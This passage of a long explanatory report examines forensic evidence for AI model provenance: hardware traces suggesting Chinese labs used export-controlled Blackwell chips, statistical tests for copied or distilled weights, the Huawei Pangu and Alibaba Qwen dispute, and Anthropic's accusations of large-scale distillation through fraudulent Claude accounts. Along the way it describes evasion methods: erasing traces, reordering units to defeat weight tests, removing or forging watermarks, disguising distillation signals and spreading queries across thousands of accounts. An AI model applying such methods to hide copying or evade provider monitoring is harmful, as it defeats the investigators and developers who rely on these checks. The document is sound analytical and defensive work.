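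The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. In the table, "AMD excluded" refers to the one alternative DePue identified, a specially configured chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching Nvidia chips | Reproduced on a real Blackwell | AMD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200, GB300 | No | No |
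| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200, B300 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200, GB300 | Yes | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200, GB300 | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | GB200, GB300 | No | No |

These are probably five independent results, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training. Each developer's earlier models have Hopper traces, the last being DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), MiniMax-M2.7 (April) and Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash (August). A flaw in the method that produced false Blackwell readings would have to start on a different date for each company, which is hard to imagine.

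Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, has traces of both hardware generations. Most of its weights date from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cited the model as an example of its claim that developers had trained most of the open models on a mix of the two generations. Unemployment Labs reported no such pattern. K2.7-Code does show that Moonshot carried a model over from one generation of hardware to another.

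The newest models that DePue could read from five large Chinese developers (Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun) all have the Hopper layout and no Blackwell trace. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed only for AI work. That makes LongCat-2.0 a useful control, because the method should find no Nvidia trace in it, and DePue found none.

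None of this clears the other companies. They may have newer models that they haven't published, or may have produced starting values on Hopper chips and trained on other hardware. DePue also recovered no trace from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although DeepSeek's two earlier V4 models both had one. Ordinary engineering can erase traces, and developers can remove them on purpose. An outsider who finds no trace cannot tell whether it was erased by accident, removed on purpose, or never there.

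In February 2026, before the V4 models came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of it (The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The V4-Flash weights that DeepSeek released in April still had 445 untouched rows. Either DeepSeek did not know about this kind of trace, or it saw no need to hide it. Developers have known about the trace since November, so its absence from a later model will be even weaker evidence about the hardware than it is now.

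### Could the chips have been AMD's?

PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips. The MI300X has 304 compute units, which correspond roughly to Nvidia's cores, and an operator can activate only some of them. DePue reproduced both Blackwell layouts on a real MI300X by running it with 148 and then 152 active units.

He distinguished the two manufacturers' chips by a small difference in how they carry out one calculation. In V4-Flash he found 377 preserved values that would have come out differently on the two. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's, which identifies the chips used for V4-Flash as Nvidia's. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

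The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD "very unlikely" for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in the same unusual way. The argument is good for MiniMax-M3, since there is no obvious reason to run 148 of 304 units. It is a little weaker for the four models with the 152-core layout, because an operator who split every chip in half would get that layout without aiming for it. Tom's Hardware also sees little reason to split the chips this way, and none of these developers is reported to have such a cluster.

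The manufacturer makes little difference to the licensing question, because the United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China as well. It does matter for tracing the machines, since an investigator who wrongly assumed Nvidia made them would ask the wrong company for its sales records.

### Starting on one machine and training on another

A chip produces the starting values in a moment, while training takes weeks or months, so the trace is evidence about the first step only. Unemployment Labs writes in its report that the trace "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. DePue was less careful when he announced the result on X, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces the post, and much of the press followed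 it. Mahadik, in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, opens by stating that companies used the chips for training, and adds only further down that the findings do not show that the models were trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

Developers usually create the starting values on the cluster that will do the training, as the first step of the same job. A company that switched machines after creating them would need a reason, most likely that it had a few Blackwell machines and a much larger stock of older chips. All four companies had worked with Hopper chips before. The trace cannot rule out a switch. One B300 was enough to reproduce the rows in V4-Flash, so the result would look the same whether DeepSeek had one such chip or five thousand.

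Starting training on Blackwell chips and then switching to Chinese-made ones is less plausible. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to train large ones from scratch. There are exceptions, such as an image model that Zhipu says it trained entirely on domestic chips.

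DeepSeek's two V4 models also count against the idea that it used only a few test machines. One has the layout of the B200 and B300, the other that of the GB200 and GB300, and the company released both in the same month. If it had only borrowed some Blackwell hardware to start the runs, it would have needed two different kinds of system. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek trained both models on Blackwell chips, and most people in the industry would probably think this likely, but the weights do not prove it.

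### Whose chips, and in which country

A B300 in Johor produces the same numbers as a B300 in Hangzhou, so the weights don't show where the chip was or who owned it. The trace supports the first of the six claims behind an accusation of unlicensed transfer, that somebody used a controlled item, and it points to a likely user. It doesn't establish whether the chip was in a forbidden place or whether anybody broke a rule, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges.

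The four companies could have rented the chips abroad, which most lawyers thought lawful before November 2026. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Soha reports that the Chinese start-up INF Tech allegedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through servers in Indonesia.

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. The trace in the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the GB300, but it would also fit a GB200, and it can't distinguish the acquired servers from the Thai ones. If the acquired servers were in China, somebody broke American rules to get them there, while renting servers in Thailand might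 have been legal under those rules.

The trace can still narrow a search for the machines behind K3 to GB200 and GB300 systems. Investigators can set aside shipments of eight-chip B200 servers, though those could matter for Kimi K2.7-Code or MiniMax-M3. The trace also gives a latest possible date for the chip's first use, because the chip must have produced the starting values before the developer published the model.

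### How many chips?

Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of each training run, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The calculation is short:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses to process each token, or word fragment. The factor 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations that training needs per parameter per token. Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, which Unemployment Labs puts at 35%.

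Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24, operations. A chip rated at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, running at 35% utilisation for 75 days, completes about 5.7 × 10^21, so the run needs about 1,600 chips. At 20% utilisation it would need about 2,800, and at 35% over four months it would need about 1,000. The weights contain no record of utilisation or of the length of the run.

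| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

For each model, the highest estimate is eight to eighteen times the lowest. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. This match is encouraging, but it is only one check, on a model whose details were already public. All five estimates assume that the chips that produced the starting values also did the training, and they are meaningless if that is wrong.

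News outlets report different figures. iXBT gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, while the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Financial Express puts the cost of some clusters at $200 million to $300 million each, while the version of the report with the smaller numbers puts the largest at $150 million to $200 million. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* says that Unemployment Labs revised the report on 12 November, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions. It also says that the authors are not confident in the estimates.

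These numbers are weak evidence of the scale of smuggling. If a Blackwell chip equals about two and a half H100s, the five runs would have taken 16,500 to 23,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of what had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The runs would also fit within a single large data centre in Malaysia. The weights alone don't support the report's further suggestion that the companies have probably spent billions of dollars on controlled chips.

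### Who has checked the result

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the findings independently, but he has not named them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers and have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, so they are not neutral. This conflict of interest matters less than it would for testimony, because a sceptic can test whether a chip reproduces the published numbers.

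In mid-November few outsiders had checked DePue's results. Soha cites a 14 November analysis by the site New Runtime, which found that DePue's public code came with data for only five sets of weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro were missing, so the data covered at most four of the six models. No outside group had repeated all the tests on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers his scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs to reviewers on request.

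Repeating the DeepSeek-V4-Flash test should be cheap, since it requires the official weight files, the seed and some rented time on a B300 and an H100. A blind test would be harder and more useful. Developers would supply models whose hardware they have never disclosed, and DePue would try to identify it. This would show how often the method fails, which can't be determined from 24 cases with known answers. Independent work on the AMD question would also help, since it remains open for five of the six models.

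The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four companies in the reports it reviewed in mid-November, and DeepSeek had not answered Reuters in February either. Their silence is weak evidence, because companies often have legal reasons not to discuss their suppliers. But each of the four must know where its model was started and trained, and a contract with a data centre outside China could explain a Blackwell trace without any smuggling.

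## Testing whether one model was derived from another

A hardware trace links published weights to a type of chip. The same weights can also show whether a developer built its model on someone else's. Suppose an AI lab discovers that an intruder copied its best model's weights, and eight months later a rival releases a model that gives suspiciously similar answers. The tests the lab can run depend on how much of the rival's model it can access.

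| What the lab has | Test | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's published weights | Compare the two sets of weights | Copied weights, even after long retraining |
| Only the rival's answers, or its probabilities for each token | Compare how the two models respond to the same prompts | Unusual similarity, which can have several causes |
| A mark that it planted before the theft | Look for the mark in the rival's model | A copy of the marked model |

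### Comparing the weights

A copied model inherits the weights that training produced from the original's random starting values. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models started from independent random values. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which do small calculations in parallel. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 in another if the developers started separately, but the units normally still correspond if one developer started from the other's weights.

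The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how close the pairing is to the natural order, in which unit 1 is paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely. The p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good between independent models, is therefore exact, whatever data the developers used. With ten units, the natural order would come up by chance once in 3.6 million tries.

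Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. In 69 pairs, one model came from the other or both came from a common ancestor. The test flagged all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. Only one of the 16 p-values for that pair fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

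Reordering a model's units before publishing it defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another, which checks whether two connected parts of a layer line up in the same way across the two models. A reordering that leaves the model's behavior unchanged has to move both parts together. The new version also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 independent pairs its results were distributed as true p-values would be.

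### Comparing the answers

If the rival sells access but keeps its weights private, the lab can only send prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a formal test that works under this limit. The tester sends the same *T* short prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several control models. The controls should be as similar as possible to the suspected parent in purpose and ability, but the tester must be sure that none is an ancestor of the suspect. The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete in the same way.

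The statistic is *μ*, the share of prompts on which the suspected parent gives the same next token as the suspect. Each control *i* has its own share, *μᵢ*. If the rival trained its model independently, the suspect should agree with the suspected parent no more often than with a good control. The null hypothesis for each control is therefore *μ* ≤ *μᵢ*, and the tester must reject it for every control before claiming a relationship. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives

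z = (*μ* − *μᵢ*) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*),

where *p* is the average of the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a *z* at least this large if the two true shares were equal.

Several comparisons give chance several opportunities, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With three controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest below 0.05. Here is an invented case with 1,000 prompts, in which the suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 420:

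| Control | Prompts on which it agrees with the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 290 | 6.1 | below 0.000000001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 330 | 4.2 | 0.00002 | 0.025 |
| A | 350 | 3.2 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the tester reports that the suspect derives from the suspected parent. The tester then adds a control D, trained on much the same data as the suspected parent, and measures its agreement with the suspect on 400 prompts. For control D, *z* is only 0.9 and the p-value is 0.18, so the tester can no longer report derivation. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, *z* for control D rises to 2.9 and the tester reports derivation again. The models are no more closely related than before, but the test can now detect a difference of two percentage points.

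Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. On the set of smallest models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%. Poor controls lowered that share much further, to less than 10% when four were picked at random from the same set.

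The 5% limit covers only errors that come from using a limited number of prompts, not false positives that arise because two developers trained on the same web pages. The share of positives that are correct also depends on how many of the tested models are copies, and most of the models in these benchmarks were derived from others. If a test catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of independent models, and one suspect in a hundred is a copy, about 30% of its positives will be correct. A lab that screens every new model on the internet should therefore expect most positives to be false, while a lab that already has evidence of a theft can give a positive much more weight.

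A model's parent is hardest to distinguish from its close relatives, so testing a method only against unrelated models does not show that it can identify the parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) tried to find the base model of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, choosing among 33 candidates. It ranked the true base first for only one of the five, although the top-ranked model in the other four cases was a relative from the same developer. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) includes such relatives in its benchmark, which has 22 documented parent links among 34 models and requires a method to distinguish each suspect's parent from siblings and ancestors as well as from unrelated models.

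### Marks planted in advance

A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by planting a mark before anyone copies the model. One method is to train the model to answer a secret string of characters with a secret reply. If the reply is eight tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, an unrelated model has about one chance in 10^40 of producing it. A sibling trained without the mark would not produce it either. The developer must be able to prove it chose the string and reply before the dispute began, for example by leaving a sealed copy of both with a third party.

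Watermarking instead marks the text a model generates. At each step, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that. A student model trained on watermarked text may pick up the preference for green tokens, so a watermark can in principle reveal distillation as well as copying.

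Marks planted in a parent model often don't survive the copier's later changes. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that later training can weaken or remove watermarks. Nikolić and colleagues add that planting a mark means changing how the parent is trained, which may make it a worse model. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can imitate a provider's watermark, and so could frame an innocent company. Investigators therefore need to check any mark they find for forgery, and the absence of a mark proves almost nothing about whether a model was copied.

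### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known public accusation of copied weights involves two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters that uses a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which only part of the model works on each token. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that accused Huawei of building Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, which means enlarging it into a mixture of experts and then training it further.

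*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their attention matrices, which control how a model relates each token to earlier ones. Each layer of a language model has four of these matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, layer by layer, to get four curves per model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

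They also checked the method on known cases. Alibaba had made its own Qwen1.5-MoE by upcycling a smaller Qwen model, and the curves of those two look alike, as do those of Llama 3.1 70B and a version that Nvidia fine-tuned. Pangu and Qwen also resemble each other in their feed-forward matrices, another part of each layer. These are reasons to take the accusation seriously, but the paper's own figures and the better tests described above suggest several objections:

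- Each curve has only one point per layer, a few dozen in all, and smooth curves correlate easily. The numbers from 1 to 50 and their squares have a correlation of 0.97.
- Models within the Qwen family reached correlations as high as 0.9 with each other, so 0.927 is not far above the range for models that merely share a developer's methods.
- Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if no innocent pair scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate of false alarms could be about 5%.
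- They did not train two models by the same recipe from different random starts, as Zhu and colleagues did. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the similarity comes from the recipe.

The paper also carelessly gives the amount of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The correlation justifies a better test but doesn't settle the question. Both models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could compare their hidden units directly. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), which presents another way of comparing weights, describes its method as "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity".

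Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That plausibly explains the notice, because developers often reuse the code that runs a model, which doesn't require taking the weights.

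Nobody has established who the accusers are. The paper names six people, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but the Internet Archive kept a copy, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The accusers' anonymity matters little because anyone can repeat the calculation.

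The anonymous writer of a letter, who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu team, alleged that another group inside the company had passed off a retrained Qwen model as its own. The letter also describes an earlier model with about 135 billion parameters. The group said it had adapted that model from an older Pangu, but the writer alleged that it came from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, with added layers. As evidence, the writer said that the older Pangu had 107 layers while the 135-billion-parameter model had only 82, and that the latter's parameters were distributed much like Qwen's.

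Huawei could easily check these details, but outsiders would have difficulty doing so. If the details are right, Huawei staff had retrained a Qwen model once, which would make the accusation about Pangu Pro MoE more believable but would not prove it. The resemblance in parameters is the same kind of evidence that HonestAGI offered, so it does not answer the objections to that statistic.

DIGITIMES reports that Wang Yunhe, who became director of the lab and head of the Pangu models in 2025, has since resigned, and that his departure revived scrutiny of the dispute. People resign for many reasons, so his resignation is not evidence of where the weights came from. Huawei had rejected the accusation, and the dispute remained unresolved.

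### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Users regularly post screenshots of one company's model introducing itself as Claude, made by Anthropic, or as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model could learn to do this from millions of stolen answers, or from ordinary web pages, because people have been posting conversations with chatbots online since late 2022. Some developers train on public collections of chatbot answers without contacting the company that made the chatbot. An operator can also give a model a name in hidden instructions. A developer careful to hide the copying would train the wrong name out.

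The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose 30% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 20% of other models do too. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought distillation was 50% likely before seeing a screenshot of a model doing this should now think it is 60% likely.

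### Detecting distillation

Tests for distillation are weaker than tests for copied weights because a copy starts with billions of the original's weights, while a distilled student learns only from the teacher's text and may have learned similar habits from other sources. *TokenPrint* compared several models' answers with those of DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the teacher R1. Two students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 agreed with V3 on 85% of prompts, and two Qwen3 models that were not among those students agreed on 86%. Weight tests don't help either, since Zhu and colleagues define a distilled student as independent of its teacher. A negative result on a weight test can therefore clear a rival of copying weights without showing whether it used distillation.

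Rawat and colleagues get further by using an earlier version of the suspect model as a reference. They collect answers from each candidate teacher, then measure how much more probable those answers are under the new version than under the old one. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −1.40 to −1.10 for teacher A's answers and from −1.35 to −1.20 for teacher B's. The gains are 0.30 and 0.15, a margin of 0.15, so A is the more likely teacher. The researchers decide whether any distillation occurred by comparing the margin with a threshold, which they set using models whose history they know.

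The results depend heavily on which question the test has to answer:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Name the teacher from four candidates, for students the researchers distilled themselves | 19 of 19 |
| Name the teacher from ten candidates, for seven public models distilled from R1 | 7 of 7 |
| The same seven models, using only R1's final answers | 0 of 7 |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher, for a new student of a familiar teacher | 63 of 76 (83%) |
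| The same decision for an unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 (61%) |

The perfect scores come from cases where the researchers knew that one of the candidates was the teacher. An accuser first has to determine whether any candidate is the teacher. The true teacher was missing from the list in half of the 76 cases, so a coin toss would get 50%. With an unfamiliar teacher, the method also named a wrong one for 5 of the 19 students when the right one was absent. It did better on the seven public models, deciding 26 of 28 cases correctly, but they all had the same teacher.

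The drop to zero is the biggest problem for accusations against users of commercial models. R1 shows the long reasoning it writes before an answer, while closed models often show only the answer or a summary, so an outsider can't collect the text that made the test work. The owner of a closed model has the hidden reasoning, but a rival who saw only the answers could not have trained on it.

Detection also depends on the type of teacher. When the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, which does not produce such reasoning, the full test detected only one of its seven students. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also disguise the signal. In one experiment, they cut correct identification from 100% to 50%, and adding examples of the student's own writing raised it to only 75%.

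OpenAI's o1 and o3 leave a more specific trace because they use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do. Rawat and colleagues replaced those characters with plain codes and measured how much a model's preference for o1's text weakened. It weakened by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students of o1, and by at most 0.037 for models they did not expect to be distilled from it. They tested only 100 prompts and call the result a cue, not standalone evidence.

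Rawat and colleagues also applied the main method to models whose history is disputed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, from March 2025, gave answers closer to DeepSeek-R1's than its November 2024 preview had. DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions, so distillation is plausible. Among the candidate teachers for R1, o1 ranked near the top, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview. They call these results preliminary because the candidate teachers have probably learned from one another and a real model may have several teachers. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which is not neutral about DeepSeek, but the code is public.

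### What a positive result leaves open

Even if the lab's weight test proves that its model and the rival's are related, it doesn't show which came first. Release dates show the order only if neither company delayed its release. The test also doesn't rule out a shared ancestor, since two companies that each start from Llama 2 will produce related models without seeing each other's files. The lab can check for this by testing both models against the public models that either company might have used.

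The owner may also have released the weights publicly. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. Meta had published Llama 2, so Mistral had not stolen it. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer had leaked Miqu, which no comparison of weights could have revealed. Alibaba had likewise published Qwen 2.5 14B, under a licence that lets others modify it and sell the result. If Pangu does descend from it, Huawei would have misstated the model's origin, and perhaps left out an acknowledgement, but it would not have stolen the weights.

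Private licences are harder for outsiders to detect. A company may have licensed the weights to a partner whose contract allowed it to pass them on to the rival. The lab in the example knows which licences it has granted, so it can rule this out, but a journalist would have to ask both companies. If the lab never published the model or licensed it to anyone, theft is by far the most likely explanation. The rival might still have bought the file from the intruder, or from someone who claimed to own it. To find out, investigators would have to trace the break-in through account and network records.

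## Tracing mass querying and break-ins to the organisation behind them

Copying a model through its answers and stealing its weights both require connecting to the developer's computers, and the developer keeps records of those connections. For each question sent to a model such as Claude, the provider can usually see which account sent it, who paid for the account, the network address, the time and the text. It also sees request metadata, which the sender's software attaches automatically and which may include the program's name and version or a user identifier. Outsiders have none of these records and must judge an accusation by what the accuser publishes.

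The provider has to show that many accounts belong to one operation, and then that a particular organisation runs it. Most signals are much more useful for linking the accounts than for identifying the organisation.

| Signal | What the provider infers | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | One person or firm pays for all the accounts | A reseller paying on behalf of unrelated customers; a thief using stolen cards |
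| Same network addresses | The users are in one place or share a relay | An office, a university or a commercial privacy service with thousands of users |
| Synchronised timing | Software is sharing out one job among the accounts | Unrelated jobs that start on the hour; a popular app built on the model |
| Use around the clock | A program is asking the questions | A customer service bot; customers in several time zones |
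| Near-identical prompts | Somebody is collecting training data on one skill | A template copied from the web; a benchmark test; a firm processing invoices |
| Request metadata | A particular firm's staff or software sent the request | A former employee; copied or falsified settings |
| Quick move to a new model | The operators are watching the provider | A reseller or app that always offers the newest model |
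| Reports from other firms | The same operators are active elsewhere | Firms that have already told each other whom to suspect |

Suppose 800 accounts share three credit cards, send nearly identical prompts and all stop sending requests for the same four minutes. If each fact is 20 times more probable in a coordinated pool than among unrelated customers, and the facts are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 8,000, so the provider can be almost certain that it has found a pool. But a reseller also pays with a few cards and passes its customers' traffic through one system, which may fail for four minutes. The shared cards and the simultaneous pause are therefore almost no evidence of whether the pool belongs to an AI lab or a reseller.

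An account with a real, paying owner may still be used by someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets software use an account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Looking up the account holder during those weeks would have identified the company whose key was stolen.

### The accusation of February 2026

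In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so anyone there who opens an account is likely to break its rules, whatever they use it for.

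Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific lab "with high confidence", without defining the phrase. It cited network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence differs between the labs:

- DeepSeek's accounts, with over 150,000 exchanges, had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at the company.
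- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types for over 3.4 million exchanges. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million. Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

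A link to named employees is the best of these signals, because a reseller's shared cards and addresses cannot explain it, but it doesn't show what the employees were doing. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few enough to be ordinary testing, since running Claude through 50 benchmarks of 3,000 questions each would take that many. The case for distillation therefore depends on the prompts. Some asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is useful training data but not much use in a benchmark. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which developers do in both training and testing.

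The evidence on MiniMax has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Testing is unlikely to explain 13 million exchanges, but Anthropic mentions no individual employees, and the match with the company's product plans is weak evidence because AI companies release models so often.

Anthropic published the totals, its descriptions and one prompt that "approximates" those it saw, but not the addresses, payment records, metadata fields it used or names of its partners. It has a good reason to withhold these, since the accused would learn from the details which traces to remove, and the records contain personal data. It says it shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. They can check some of the work, but most are competitors of the accused or branches of the US government. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could have examined the same records for the public.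 None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

### Seven companies in September

Uren (2026) reports that Anthropic also named Alibaba in June, for a campaign it said ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic's September report named seven companies, again with "high confidence". Zhipu, in the table below, trades abroad as Z.ai.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
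|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

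The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its fortnight, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months and roughly half of Alibaba's. The table also does not show that DeepSeek's activity grew eightyfold after February, because Anthropic may have become better at recognising it and the February post gives no dates for its count.

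Volume per account is an unreliable guide too. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's operation at its peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. No single Moonshot account would have stood out, so the evidence against Moonshot has to come from the connections between accounts.

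The best evidence in the September report may come from how much the accused companies relied on Claude. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to help build internal systems for developing models, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Requests like these can contain code, file names and project names from inside the company. They may also be the basis for Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, which the questions and answers alone would not show. Anthropic has not published any of this material.

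#### Requests from somebody else's customers

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. One such request came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. By Anthropic's account, the operator thought he was using DeepSeek, but an analyst who read only the text might have concluded that a Russian defence contractor had a Claude account. Because the content of a forwarded request identifies the person who typed it, analysts need the account to identify who forwarded it.

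Another possible explanation is a dishonest routing service. Many people reach Chinese models through independent services that pass requests to whichever model the customer chose, and one of these could take an order for Moonshot's Kimi and send it to Claude without Moonshot's knowledge. Anthropic could test for this by buying access to Kimi directly from Moonshot, sending it questions that contain invented words, and searching its own records for those words. If they turned up within seconds, Moonshot or a supplier it had chosen must have forwarded them. Anthropic does not say whether it tried this, but it does say that DeepSeek tagged requests that came through certain coding tools and forwarded only some of those. That detail suggests that Anthropic had seen part of DeepSeek's system.

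### When a lab buys the conversations

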